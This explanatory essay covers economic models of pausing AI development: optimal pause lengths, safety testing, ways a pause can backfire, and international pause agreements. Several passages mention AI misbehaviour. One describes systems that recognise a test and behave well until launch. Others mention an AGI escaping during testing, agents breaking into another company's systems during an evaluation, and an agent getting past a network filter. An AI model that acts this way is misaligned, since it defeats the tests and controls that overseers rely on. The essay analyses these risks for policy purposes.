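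Houlden published a correction in August 2025. The program had found local optima, meaning pauses that were better than slightly different ones but not the best overall, and some of the pauses it reported as zero should have been positive. With γ = 2, for example, a planner who discounts at 2% a year should pause for about 14 years and then run AI for about six. At a discount rate of 4%, the best pause is about five years. In both cases, pausing raises total welfare by less than 1% (own calculations from Houlden's assumptions). Houlden's AI makes people rich within a few years, so a higher discount rate shortens the pause, as it did in Bostrom's model when AI greatly improved life.

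### Does going slower add up to more risk?

The danger in Houlden's model builds up for as long as AI runs. Trammell and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in their 2026 work on growth and existential risk, distinguish state risks, which build up with time, from step risks, which come with each advance. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to AI. Developers who move at half speed spend twice as long at every level of capability, which doubles the state risk, but they make the same advances, so the step risk is unchanged. If each kind of risk made up half of the danger in the running case, and nobody used the extra time to improve safety, halving the speed would raise the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 28% (own calculation).

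This changes if rushed advances are more dangerous than slow ones. If halving the speed also halves the danger of each advance, it lowers the total risk as long as less than a third of the original risk builds up with time (own calculation).

In this work, people's values matter because they shape what people do as they get richer. Bostrom summarises an earlier version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, in which humanity can already build technologies that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Spending on safety rises with income, so faster growth can shorten the dangerous period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it adds risk at first. How strong this effect is depends on γ. The argument supports growth in general more than haste with AI, since a society could pause AI and still grow at 2% a year.

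### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

In Bostrom's staged model, the rate of safety progress changes once the dangerous system, artificial general intelligence (AGI), exists. He does not sharply distinguish AGI from superintelligence. Before AGI, researchers can study only weaker systems, and safety improves at a moderate rate. Once someone has built AGI but not yet deployed it widely, researchers can examine the real system, run it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. The risk then falls very fast for some weeks or months, and fast for about another year. After that, progress returns to roughly its old rate for several years, then becomes very slow.

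The best pause often ends when safety progress slows. Several of the waits reported earlier from this model were 1.3 or 6.3 years, when one stage ends and a slower one begins. The minimum rates in the table above show why. If the burst cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, more waiting is worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate only if the risk keeps falling by at least 20% a year.

Bostrom also lets the planner choose how quickly to reach AGI. In many of his scenarios the planner should speed up, because time spent just after AGI exists adds more safety than the same time spent before it. In one example, AGI would normally arrive in five years, but the planner prefers to launch 1.3 years from now. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His central results assume a ρ of 3%, and with a lower ρ the planner would be more willing to continue into the slow stages.

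The burst is plausible, but Bostrom assumes it without measuring it. He also treats the period of study as no more dangerous than ordinary life, except where he sets a higher death rate for it. If an AGI could escape while researchers were testing it, reaching AGI early to study it would be much less attractive. The advice to speed up also depends partly on the high death rate he uses.

### Letting tests decide

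A planner who fixes the launch date in advance can't use what researchers later learn about a particular system. In another version of the model, the planner does not know how dangerous AGI is when it first appears, and considers risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

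Just before the first test, the planner's average estimate of the risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. After a second consecutive pass it is down to 13%, partly because safety work continues between tests (own calculations). The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. Unless the system starts out very dangerous, the planner typically launches within a year or two.

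Testing improves expected welfare only slightly in Bostrom's results, partly because he assumes the tests are rare and crude. They can usually distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They also help only if the people in charge would delay after a failure. Another weakness is that the model omits systems that recognise a test and behave well until launch. Such a system would keep passing, and the planner would launch it sooner because of the tests.

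### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. If governments ignore the campaign and no catastrophe follows, people may stop believing later warnings. The campaign could also draw governments' attention to the strategic value of AI and intensify the race. Some supporters might turn to violence, and AI companies might unite against safety researchers.

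A pause might come too early to be useful and make people unwilling to pause again later. Badly designed rules could add paperwork without improving safety, or drive research underground and into less cooperative countries. If the rules exempted national security, work could move into military programmes with less oversight. Countries might cheat on an international agreement, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict. A resulting recession could make people more hostile to one another, and enforcing the pause could require powers that push the world towards totalitarianism.

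A pause also carries its own dangers. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during it, so that AI advances suddenly when developers resume work. The pause may also never end, and people would then permanently lose the benefits of superintelligence. While it lasts, people would remain exposed to the risks of existing AI and to other dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.

Bostrom calls these outcomes plausible but gives no probabilities, so his list cannot show that pausing is a mistake on balance. He also accepts that a failed campaign might do some good, such as attracting money for safety research. In the running case, a successful one-year pause cuts the risk by two percentage points. If a pause that backfired would add five points, pausing would lower the expected risk only if the chance of backfiring were below 29% (own calculation).

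The chance of backfiring depends on who pauses:

- A leading developer can use up its lead over competitors on extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but Bostrom puts current leads at only a few months.
- A government can impose a longer moratorium, with more risk of bureaucracy, military exemptions and a ban that outlives its purpose.
- An international ban can stop work from moving abroad, but if it is tightly enforced there is nowhere left for development to continue, so it is the most likely to become permanent.

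Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal, such as the United States and China both suspending large training runs for a fixed time and letting inspectors verify this.

### Pausing while computing power grows

Bostrom's worry about a sudden leap applies more to some pauses than to others. In Gan's scenario, which relies on judgements by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. At full speed, the risk of catastrophe over those months is 75%, and three-quarters of that risk comes in the last three months. Computing power doubles every six months even if the developer pauses.

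Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. This is because the developer waits with a fairly safe model, then resumes with four times the computing power and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the developer waits with a dangerous model. The early pause also stops helping if rapid advances are sufficiently more dangerous than slow ones, which is usually what worries people who fear a sudden leap.

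Safety research makes a much larger difference. If the developer spends the same 12 months on safety and then follows its original path, the risk falls from 75% to 15%. Starting the research at once is best even if it becomes three times as productive by the end, because early knowledge protects every later model. If half of that knowledge also becomes useless as models change, the best start moves to month nine, but this only lowers the final risk from 30% to 27%. These results count against saving a pause for the end, though the burst of progress Bostrom describes could be far larger than a tripling.

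Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. The cap is about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without safety research, the final model's risk would exceed the combined cap 57-fold. Meeting the cap takes at least 17 months of safety research with all available computing power, and the deadline allows 30 months.

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, nobody can keep both promises. At 69% or more, a developer can keep them by spending a year entirely on safety and then using all spare computing power for safety while it catches up. At 69%, this leaves a catastrophe risk of 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan leaves open whether a developer can keep both promises between 57% and 69%.

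The assumed productivity of safety work is a guess. The AI Futures Project thinks strict safety rules could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause and calculates that risk would have to fall by 8.3% a month, or 64% a year, compared with 10% a year in the running example. At that rate, Bostrom's original formula gives a wait of about two years from a 20% risk (own calculations).

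Gan does not weigh lost services against lower risk, so value judgments matter only when the regulator chooses the cap and the deadline. Gan also assumes that developers comply, that assessors can measure the monthly risk, and that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts.

### Pausing alone or together

The one-year deadline represents a rival who might catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models that rival directly. The rival is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader who stopped, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

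If both countries race, the probability of global catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research, lowers it to 29%, and a pause by both lowers it to 27%. The rival's cooperation therefore adds little to a one-year pause. It helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, which lowers the risk to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36.

These figures assume that the danger ends worldwide when the first country completes development, perhaps because that country can then defend everyone. If the follower's development remains dangerous until it finishes, a 24-month mutual pause leaves the risk at 79%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depends on the first country's ability to end the danger elsewhere.

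Other rules can do harm when only one country follows them. A monthly risk cap lowers the danger from the leader's own AI, but in this model it raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up and has AI that is highly capable but less safe than the leader's.

A mutual pause also becomes harder to maintain over time. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret if it started cheating when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. This leaves the other country less time to respond, so inspectors must find cheating sooner, which costs more. In Gan's main example, the agreement stays worthwhile to both countries for 18.9 months.

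| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

*Results from Gan.*

The dates depend on what each government thinks it would gain from cooperating, cheating or racing, and Gan chooses those values for illustration. With the scenario's own catastrophe risks, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Even in the main example, monitoring only makes cheating unattractive, and a country that cheated at the start would still have a 68% chance of escaping detection until it was too late. Such an agreement could support the one- or two-year pauses that often suit living people, but not the 29-year pause that suited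 a planner who counts future generations.

### What the pauses of 2026 bought

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower AI development. According to Gan, he argues that slowing capability gains could provide a year or two for safety testing and for research on how models work and how to make them pursue intended goals. He also thinks current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism but doesn't think it gives regulators a number they could rely on, since nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe.

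| Yearly fall in risk | Risk after two weeks | Risk after one year | Risk after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.99% | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| 10% | 19.9% | 18% | 16.2% |
| 64% (Gan's assumption) | 19.2% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

*Own calculations from a 20% starting risk.*

AI companies' own pauses have been much shorter. OpenAI, in *Path to Astra* (2026), described a two-week halt in August to some training of its latest models, after its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Pauses this short could barely change a 20% risk if safety improved only with time, but they may have let the companies fix particular faults.

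Some faults remained after the August pause. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The incident shows that a system can cause trouble while its developers are still training it, which Bostrom's staged model largely leaves out. The August pause may still have helped, because nobody knows how many such incidents would have happened without it. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again, this time without a fixed end date, and said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.
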